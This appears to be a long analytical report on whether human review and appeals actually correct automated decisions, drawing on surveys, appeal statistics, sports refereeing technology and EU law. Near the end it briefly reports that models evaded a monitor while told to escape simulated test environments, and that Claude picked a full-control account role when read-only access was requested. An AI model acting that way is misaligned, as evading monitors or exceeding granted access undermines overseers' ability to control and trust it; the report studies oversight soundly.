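A comparison of two versions of the system supports the same conclusion. In one, the AI made suggestions and a human decided on every applicant. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and the human chose among those who passed. Only the first version let a human accept someone the AI would have rejected, yet participants preferred it by just three percentage points, and their preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes.

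This is good evidence that people do not value review in proportion to the errors it could fix, but it does not show that they value review as a sign of respect. Respondents may have doubted that an employer with such a bad system would run a decent appeal, or assumed that an employer who offers appeals is more careful than the stated error rate implies. They also may not have thought it through. Their average pay and hourly rate imply that the survey took about five minutes.

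### Where people trust the machine more

Human review should reassure people only if they trust the humans. *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020) reports a representative survey of 958 Dutch adults, most of whom expected AI to make fairer decisions than people would. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. They also cite one in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few Black officers.

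People's judgments of fairness also depend on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which people found algorithms and human managers about equally fair at scheduling work, but thought algorithms were less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating staff.

None of these studies tested review of a trusted machine by a distrusted official, which could plausibly lower acceptance. A driver who likes the traffic camera because it does not register his race would have little reason to welcome an officer who can choose which fines to cancel.

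### A real refusal may feel different

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated procedures without knowing the results, and the job seekers chose between systems before anyone had rejected them. Outside the laboratory, people often start to think about the procedure only after a decision has gone against them. Chen and colleagues' participants knew that John Smith had lost and stayed in jail, but they were judging someone else's case. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people affected by a decision react differently from observers.

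The vignettes also leave out the time a real appeal takes and the chance that it fails. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 100 of the applicants appeal, and 20 win. An experiment that mentions the right to appeal may estimate how all 1,000 feel about having it, but it doesn't measure how the other 80 feel after filling in the forms, waiting a month and being refused again. Some of them may feel that the bank took them seriously, while others may be angrier than if they had never appealed. In football, too, English fans liked the idea of video review much more before they had experienced it.

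Participants in vignette studies know who made the decision and what safeguards exist. A real applicant may receive a two-line email and never find out that software wrote it or that they could have appealed.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of acceptance, because people often have little choice but to take part. On a five-point scale, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still planned to apply.

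It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the benefit of human review. If people care most about procedure when they lose, those who are actually refused something could value a good appeal more than participants who only read about a refusal, and a bad appeal could make them angrier.

### A reviewer who cannot change anything

The job seekers knew only that a human would review a rejection, not how often that reviewer changed the result. An employer whose reviewer corrected no mistakes could have described its appeals in the same words as one whose reviewer corrected them all, and would have gained the same 15.6 points.

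People also respond well to other measures that have little substance. In the German experiment, a letter that cited only the "applicable regulations", without explaining the decision, raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. Wang and colleagues also cite Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to help much.

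An organisation that wants the cheapest way to get its decisions accepted therefore has a reason to copy the lender whose appeals desk never changes a decision. Its customers may be worse off than they would be with no reviewer if they trust the desk and stop looking for another way to challenge a refusal.

A reviewer can lack power without anybody intending it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. A reviewer who sees only a score and has a minute per case is unlikely to catch many of the machine's mistakes. To deserve the trust people place in human review, reviewers need the facts of the case, enough time to consider them and the authority to change the result.

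Some legal rights also guarantee little. According to Wang and colleagues, New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but does not require employers to provide one. By contrast, where the European Union's data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects, it generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

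Publishing the overturn rate would help outsiders spot a powerless reviewer, but it would not show how many errors the reviewer missed. Suppose a bank changes 20 decisions after 1,000 appeals. It could ask independent experts to re-examine a random sample of the 980 failed appeals, with access to the full files. If they found that 5% of the sample should have succeeded, that would suggest the reviewers missed about 49 errors, more than twice as many as they corrected.

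## How well do people correct automated decisions?

People who check a machine's decisions catch some of its mistakes, miss many and add a few of their own. In experiments, people usually do better with a machine's help than without it. But when the machine is more accurate than the person, it tends to do better alone than with a person involved. Human review therefore doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate, even if people like having it.

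### Accepting too much and overriding too much

People who sign off on automated decisions can fail in two ways. They may accept a wrong output because it came from a machine, which is called automation bias and lowers the share of errors corrected in the error formula. They may also replace a right output with a wrong one, which is called a wrongful override and raises the share of right decisions reversed.

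Automation bias includes both following a machine's bad advice and making errors of omission, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a doctor might treat a harmless shadow as a tumour because the software marked it, or overlook a real tumour because the software did not mark it. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

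To measure the effect of bad advice, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a common method in which people decide first and then see the machine's output. Researchers count how often people change a right answer to the machine's wrong one. The same method can also measure how often people keep a wrong answer after seeing a right one.

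*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following wrong AI advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, so it probably understates automation bias. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that people always trust machines too much.

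### What pushes reviewers each way?

Rare errors encourage reviewers both to approve wrong decisions and to override right ones. If software gets 99% of its decisions right, a reviewer who approves everything will be right just as often, and will soon see little reason to look closely. But a more sceptical reviewer who overrode just 2% of the right decisions would create more errors than there were to fix.

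A heavy caseload makes each correction more of a burden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time limits as less clear.

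Workload can also lead people to wrongly override systems that raise alarms. People who receive many false alarms often stop relying on the system. A fraud investigator with 200 alerts to clear by evening may start dismissing whole categories of them, including the few that are correct.

People who see the machine's answer first may not move far from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. It may also make them more attached to their own answer, which could lead to more wrongful overrides.

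Reviewers' habits can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Whether that made their decisions better or worse depends on how good the tool was.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or tested experts on tasks that did not match their jobs. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

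### Clicking "approve"

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, often have to approve the agent's actions one at a time. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

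Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. It is more telling that about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to let some commands run without asking.

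To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The overlap between the two affects how well a person can catch what a machine misses. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. They would have stopped about 17 if they had done as well on these commands as on the rest. Adding the testers' check to the automated one would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

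Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. But the artificial setting was the same throughout, so it is unlikely to explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session.

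Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. Some of these rejections are probably changes of mind rather than corrections, but they suggest that people can still review an agent's work if they get fewer and better requests.

### Ben Green's objection

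Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection these policies assume. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which reduces the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for the harm that algorithms do. An agency could buy a bad system and require an official to approve each decision. The requirement would help to legitimise the system, and the agency could blame the official when something went wrong.

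Later evidence supports the first claim only in part. The testers who approved dangerous commands fit it well, but the experts who showed little automation bias in their own work do not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organisational design. Reviewers need to know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see how confident it is and why. They also must not be penalised at work for slowing things down. On this view, a well-designed sign-off might still work where a badly designed one has failed.

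Green's first claim is more convincing as a criticism of rules that require only a human reviewer, because those rules don't guarantee any of these conditions. An agency could answer this criticism by planting known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

His second claim could be true even if many reviewers do well, because people are reassured by the rule rather than by reviewers' records. Job seekers valued a human appeal without being told how often appeals changed the result. Experiments on individual reviewers cannot settle whether this reassurance lets vendors and officials escape blame, because that is a question about institutions.

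### Human, machine or both?

The best broad evidence on accuracy comes from experiments that compare people working alone with people working alongside AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their earlier paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), combined results on mostly older kinds of AI.

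Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

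People generally did better with AI than without it. But in both analyses, which had almost no studies in common, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

The second comparison is demanding because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, which an organisation cannot do in advance, and luck will sometimes inflate the winner's score. The comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

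The important cases for human oversight are those in which the machine is better than the person. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that humans and AI together beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

A simple example shows how a competent person can make a good system worse. Suppose that a machine gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right, a reviewer working alone gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the results would on average be:

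| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

The reviewer and the machine disagree in 26 of the 100 cases. The machine is right in 18 of these and the reviewer in eight, but she does not know which are which. If she always insisted on her own answer, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If she overrode the machine in only a quarter of the 18 cases where it was right, she would have to override it in more than half of the other eight to improve accuracy.

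Most of these experiments tested people working with an AI assistant rather than checking finished decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about sign-off. The results also varied widely. Humans and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving people the parts they are good at instead of asking them to recheck everything. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

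AI agents did most of the work in the 2026 analysis, including finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excluded papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, so it probably doesn't cover the newest models. If those models outperform people by more than the tested ones did, reviewers have even less room to improve on the models' decisions.

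### Who appeals, and who wins?

Unlike sign-off, an appeal gives the reviewer a selected set of cases, and often new information. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, where many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under the federal programme for older and disabled people. These plans denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

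KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, among the largest insurers, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in privately run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans bought on the federal insurance marketplace. The newer Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% does not necessarily mean that appeals became harder to win. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

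The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge online platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled from the platforms' own reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

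Facebook users filed about one complaint for every 11 posts removed in the first half of 2025, though some complaints were about earlier removals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals, 2.25 million complaints and 786,034 restored posts.

People who lose can go to an independent body, but few do. Platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025 and lost 85.5% of those decided. This figure overstates how often a reviewer found the platform wrong, because it includes default rulings. In the year to March 2026, 72% of the decisions by one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, went to the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the body ruled against the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content, and in 88% of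 all its decisions, including defaults. The rulings are not binding, so a user who wins may remain banned.

Only one of the figures in the table concerns automated decisions alone:

| Decisions | Share reversed | Share of what? | Who made the first decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 80.7% | Appeals | People and machines, not separated |
| Denials by large US insurers, 2025 | 43–67% | Appeals of non-urgent requests | People and machines, not separated |
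| Large platforms in the EU, second half of 2025 | 39.1% | Complaints decided | People and machines, not separated |
| Facebook posts removed in the EU, first half of 2025 | 35% | Complaints | Mixed, with 81% of removals automated |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026 | 59% | Disputes where it saw the content | People and machines, not separated |
| Facebook and Instagram in the EU, first half of 2025 | 4.1% | All automated actions | Machines only |

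The 4.1% is so much lower because it is a share of all automated actions, including the many that nobody contested. For Facebook posts alone, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is probably lower than any of these because it includes actions other than removing posts, such as closing accounts. Facebook's systems closed more than 105 million accounts in those six months.

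### Why a high success rate is not an error rate

People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the results of appeals are weak evidence about the decisions that nobody appealed. In Medicare Advantage, about 380,000 denials were overturned on appeal in 2024, which is 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal figures cannot narrow the range.

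In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the success rate of appeals may have little to do with their number. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies, and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3%. Equipment decisions may have been wrong more often, or perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed them.

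Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of the posts it removed worldwide that quarter should have stayed up. That is much lower than the 35% reversal rate for complaints on Facebook in the EU. But if the same error rate applied to the 23.8 million removals in the EU, about 2.4 million were wrong, and complaints restored only a third as many posts. The reversal rate would therefore overstate how often Facebook was wrong, without showing that most of its mistakes went uncorrected. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different places and months.

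TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period. If those reversals were only 2.4% of its decisions, it must have made almost 300 million. By comparison, it removed about 104 million uploads in the following six months, according to Social Media Today. The complaints probably also covered accounts, advertisements or human decisions, so the two figures may not cover the same decisions.

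A reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that some insurance requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal. The insurer may then have decided correctly on what it had, although the patient still waited longer for treatment. The reviewer's incentives can also affect how often denials are reversed. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to re-examine their denials closely when patients first appeal, which may help explain why appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage.

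Appeals are still useful for detecting faults in automated tools. Meta monitors how many people appeal against each tool's decisions and how many of them win, and may investigate if the numbers look unusual. Software can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A sudden rise in successful appeals could help reveal a bug like that, but would not show how many people it had affected.

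### When the machine is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who is worse than the machine at a task will not improve its decisions by redoing the work and trusting her own answer. But she may be able to check an answer she could not have found. Few people can quickly work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In other cases, they can increase it, perhaps because a fluent explanation sounds convincing to someone who cannot test it.

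A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. A patient's doctor can notice that a record is missing from the file without being better than the software at assessing insurance claims. Users of AI agents know what they asked for. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch, but a person who knew little about programming could have caught it too if the request had included a plain description of what the role allowed.

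Judging an answer is much harder without such a shortcut. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied human judges who could see the output of an AI system that they knew was usually right but sometimes wrong, and concluded that giving them useful help was difficult. Their trust in the system was reasonable on average, which makes its occasional errors hard to find. A second AI system could help, but if it resembles the first, it may miss the same errors.

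Reviewers who cannot judge an answer directly may look at how the system reached it, but this is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, using a monitor that could see only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones had.

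## Which lessons from sport carry over to AI decisions?

Korean baseball and professional tennis are the closest sporting parallels to an automated loan or benefits decision. In both, a machine decides first and people deal with whatever goes wrong, so they show how such systems fail in practice. They are less useful for deciding who should get a review, because a person with a claim is in a very different position from a team.

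### Korea's automated strike zone

Korea's automatic ball-strike system made ball and strike calls more consistent. *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball* (Lee, Han and Ko, 2024) compared umpires' calls from 2021 to 2023 with the system's calls in the first half of 2024. The system's strike zone was narrower and higher than the umpires', with much sharper edges and squarer corners. Pitches just inside the top edge were called strikes 57% of the time in 2023 and 80% in 2024. The other 20% in 2024 were not necessarily mistakes, because the study used a single zone for a batter of average height, while the system adjusts the zone to each batter.

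Popular Science describes a University of Michigan study in which famous hitters walked less and struck out more in 2024 than the year before, while their overall hitting results changed less. The most likely explanation is that umpires used to favour them on close pitches, although the researchers saw no similar change among star pitchers. A player can't expose this kind of bias by challenging one call, because it appears only across many calls.

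Consistency did not make the calls easier to explain. Choi Ji-man, who hit 67 home runs in MLB before returning to Korea, asked an umpire how a certain pitch could possibly be a strike. He complained that many umpires say they don't know either (길, 2026, *이건 진짜 아니다, 국제 경쟁력 떨어져*). He also blamed ABS for nearly wiping out side-arm pitchers. Choi is only one player, but bank customers have the same problem when the clerk reading a refusal off a screen cannot give a reason for it.

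A deadline for appealing an AI decision should start when people receive the information they need to appeal. In the league's one big scandal, in April 2024, umpires covered up a missed signal, and the NC Dinos had until the next pitch to object. But the dugout tablets relied on stadium Wi-Fi, and a club official put the delay at 20 seconds to a minute, according to Bulley (2024), in *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*. The pitcher threw three more pitches before the manager came out, and the umpires rejected his protest as too late. Clubs began receiving their own earpieces nine days after the game, according to Asia Business Daily's *Real-Time Ball Judgment Confirmation Now Possible in Baseball Dugout*.

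It is hard to tell how much Korean baseball fans like the automated ball-strike system (ABS). In a league survey of 4,000 viewers, nearly everyone had heard of it (Park, 2026, *'Machines Don't Lie' ABS awareness overwhelming 94.6%*). The survey also reported 81.7% approval, but that was for rule changes such as the pitch clock and video review of half-swings, not for ABS itself.

### A line-calling system that nobody knew was off

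At Wimbledon in July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball long. The camera tracking system made no call because someone had switched it off by mistake, and three points passed before anyone noticed, according to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025). The umpire, Nico Helwerth, ordered a replay of the point, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who went on to win the match, said Helwerth told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out.

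Wimbledon had people in place to catch such a fault. Each court has a review official, a qualified umpire who watches the tracking and can advise the chair umpire, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point*. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said that this official and the Hawk-Eye official should have told Helwerth the system was down.

The fault was easy to miss because the system announces only balls that are out. Silence normally means that the ball was in, so a failure can go unnoticed for a few points. A fraud detector that has crashed also raises no alerts, and its users may conclude that there is no fraud. Such systems need a separate signal to show that they are running.

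The club removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. For 2026 it also added "out" and "fault" signals to the scoreboards, because fans had struggled to hear the automated calls, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*. The signals help spectators, but they still can't tell from a blank scoreboard whether the ball was in or the system was off.

In June 2026, a line-calling fault stopped play on every court at Wimbledon qualifying, the second disruption that week (Reuters, *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون*, 2026). Stopping was better than playing on without calls, but a fault in shared software can affect every court at once, while a line judge who loses concentration affects only one line on one court.

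Wimbledon's new video reviews do not cover electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). This makes sense because a challenge would only show the same cameras' measurement again. An appeal against a software decision is similarly pointless if the organisation reruns the same model on the same form. The reviewer needs new evidence or a different way of judging the old evidence.

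### Why a challenge quota suits teams

An average MLB team made about 350 challenges in 2026, so it had many chances to learn from its mistakes. In August the Los Angeles Dodgers lost both challenges early in one game and another in the first inning of the next. Their manager, Dave Roberts, told hitters to save challenges for moments like late innings and full counts, and to treat each turn at bat as the team's instead of their own (손, 2026, *ABS 챌린지에 뿔난 로버츠, 결국 새 가이드라인 꺼냈다*). By October there was talk of a "challenge ban" on one hitter, Andy Pages (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026, *ABS 성적표 받아보니…'100승' 다저스는 '낙제', '100패' 에인절스는 '우등생'*). The Dodgers still lost 8.5 runs on challenges over the season, while the Los Angeles Angels, a much weaker team, gained 14.

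Few people would call it unfair that a batter cannot challenge a call because a teammate wasted the team's last challenge. Both teams start each game with the same number of challenges, and Lee and colleagues note that a team with none left gets another if the game goes into an extra inning. The batter also benefits when that teammate's challenges succeed.

Errors also even out better for sports teams than for people subject to automated decisions. If a team faces 1,000 close calls in a season and 5% are wrong, it should expect about 50 errors, and in most seasons the total will be between 36 and 64. Its opponents can expect much the same. But if 1,000 people each face one automated decision with the same error rate, about 50 of them bear all the harm.

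Suppose a benefits office copied baseball and stopped hearing appeals each day after two had failed. The next person in the queue would lose her right to appeal because two strangers' appeals had failed. She would have had no say in how they used the quota and would have gained nothing if they had won.

A personal quota on challenges would not discourage hopeless appeals from people who face only one decision, because they have no reason to save a challenge for later. It would restrict people who face many decisions, such as a disabled person whose payments the office keeps reassessing, and they may have the most errors to challenge.

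Appeal fees are no better, because they exclude people who can't pay. An applicant with an even chance of recovering $200 should be willing to pay $50 to appeal, but she may not have $50. An office with too many appeals would do better to hire more reviewers, or to explain its refusals well enough for people to see when an appeal is hopeless.

### Spectators and claimants

Most surveys about sports review ask fans, who have far less at stake than a person who could lose their home after being refused housing support. Players are a closer comparison because their careers depend on the calls, but Triple-A players had reasons for preferring challenges that claimants don't share, such as wanting to keep pitch framing as part of the catcher's job.

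Fans also see far more of the system's work than claimants do. Wang and colleagues conclude from baseball that perceived accuracy matters more than technical accuracy, and that evaluators should study how people experience a system in use. This is sensible advice for a sport whose results are on television every night, but it would be risky for a benefits agency. A claimant who receives a polite, clear but mistaken refusal may report a good experience, and she cannot see that the same mistake was made in many other cases. An agency therefore has to measure accuracy separately from satisfaction.

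### Decisions without a right answer

Baseball can treat every reviewed call as correct because it defines the right answer as whatever the cameras show. Some automated decisions are nearly as easy to check, such as whether software copied the right income from a payslip, but many others depend on something nobody will ever observe.

Suppose a lender approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants and 400 of those borrowers fail to repay. The lender knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong, but not how many of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid, so anywhere from none to all of those refusals could have been wrong. If an appeals reviewer approves some of the people refused, the lender will learn whether they repay, but they are not a random sample of everyone it refused.

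Some AI decisions are partly a matter of judgement, such as whether a post is hateful or which of two applicants would make the better nurse. The nearest equivalent in sport is the Premier League's panel, which votes on fouls and often splits. An organisation that uses such a panel can measure how often its software disagrees with informed people. It should report when a vote was close, because a 3–2 decision is weak evidence that the software was wrong.

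### Who gets to change the rules?

Korea's league plans to lower the top of its automated strike zone next season. Players can comment on the change but apparently can't block it. Park Hae-min, the new president of the players' association, said on 1 December 2026 that players would discuss it at spring training and send the league their views in time to try the new zone in exhibition games. He called the change a very sensitive matter because it affects hitters and pitchers differently, as 길 (2026) reported in *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS*.

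People subject to automated decisions seldom have even that much say in the rules. Unions can bargain over software that ranks workers, and patients' groups can lobby insurers, but loan applicants usually have no organisation to represent them. Those who will be rejected next year do not yet know it, so they cannot organise in advance as players can. For most people, legislation is the nearest equivalent to a vote on the rules.

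### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly agrees. In the contract and agreement cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

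Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to add a human signature. European regulators say in their guidance that a token signature is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

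Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The EU has postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

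Article 14 does not require a person to check every decision, and it does not create a right to appeal. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Digital Services Act gives users of all but small platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as the removal of a post. Platforms must give reasons for these decisions and disclose any use of automation. They may not leave complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled. Users filed 165 million appeals in the first two years, or about 226,000 a day, so staff can hardly read each one carefully.

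The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions, but some states have narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified health professional make any decision to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may still approve a request by itself, so patients can get approvals quickly and human effort goes to the decisions that could hurt them.

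None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation can comply and still correct very few.

### Comparing designs on 10,000 decisions

In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 decisions were wrong. Suppose that in one design, human reviewers sign off on every decision, catching 30% of the errors and wrongly reversing 1% of the correct decisions. In a second design, reviewers see only appealed decisions. People appeal at the same rates as before, and reviewers again rule correctly on 90% of appeals, whether the original decision was right or wrong. A third design adds an audit of a random 5% of the unappealed decisions, by reviewers who are as accurate as those hearing appeals.

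| Design | Cases examined | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Sign-off on every case | 10,000 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Appeals | 390 | 180 | 19 | 339 |
| Appeals and an audit that reverses on one opinion | About 870 | 194 | 66 | 372 |
| Appeals and an audit that reverses only if two reviewers agree | About 870 | 192 | 24 | 332 |

Sign-off takes about 182 reviews to remove one error, after subtracting the errors that review introduces, while appeals take between two and three. The main reason is that half the appealed decisions in the example are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions.

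These results depend heavily on the invented rates. If sign-off reviewers caught 60% of errors instead of 30%, they would leave 295 errors and beat the appeals system. If they wrongly reversed 1.6% of right decisions instead of 1%, they would add about as many errors as they removed. If people made two-thirds fewer appeals, with the same mix of right and wrong decisions, appeals would remove slightly fewer errors than sign-off.

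The audit creates more errors than it fixes when one reviewer can reverse a decision. Its sample of about 480 cases contains only 15 errors. The reviewer fixes about 14 of them but also reverses about 47 correct decisions.

Requiring two reviewers to agree, as the AI Act does for matching faces, would fix about 12 errors and add five. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to misread the same documents, the second opinion adds much less protection.

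An audit is more useful for estimating how many errors nobody appealed. Even then, the raw result can mislead. The single reviewer would mark about 60 of the 480 cases as wrong, or 12.5%, which is four times the true rate. If the organisation knows the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, *s*, and the share of right ones the reviewer wrongly marks, *f*, it can correct for this:

estimated error rate = (share marked wrong − f) / (s − f)

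With these numbers, the estimate is (12.5% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or about 3.1%, which matches the 300 errors among the 9,610 unappealed cases. The organisation could learn *s* and *f* by giving the reviewer some cases with known answers.

With 480 cases, the estimate would still have a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 7%. If a panel with the full files and plenty of time made no mistakes, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points. It therefore makes sense to use the best reviewers for audits, even if the organisation cannot afford them for every appeal.

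When an auditor finds an apparent error, the organisation can tell the person affected and offer a full appeal, which gives the reviewer another source of evidence. Audits can also reveal faults that affect many people. If one software bug caused 100 of the 300 unappealed errors, it should turn up about five times in the sample, and the organisation could then recheck every case the bug might have affected.

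### Who waits, who is heard and who could consent?

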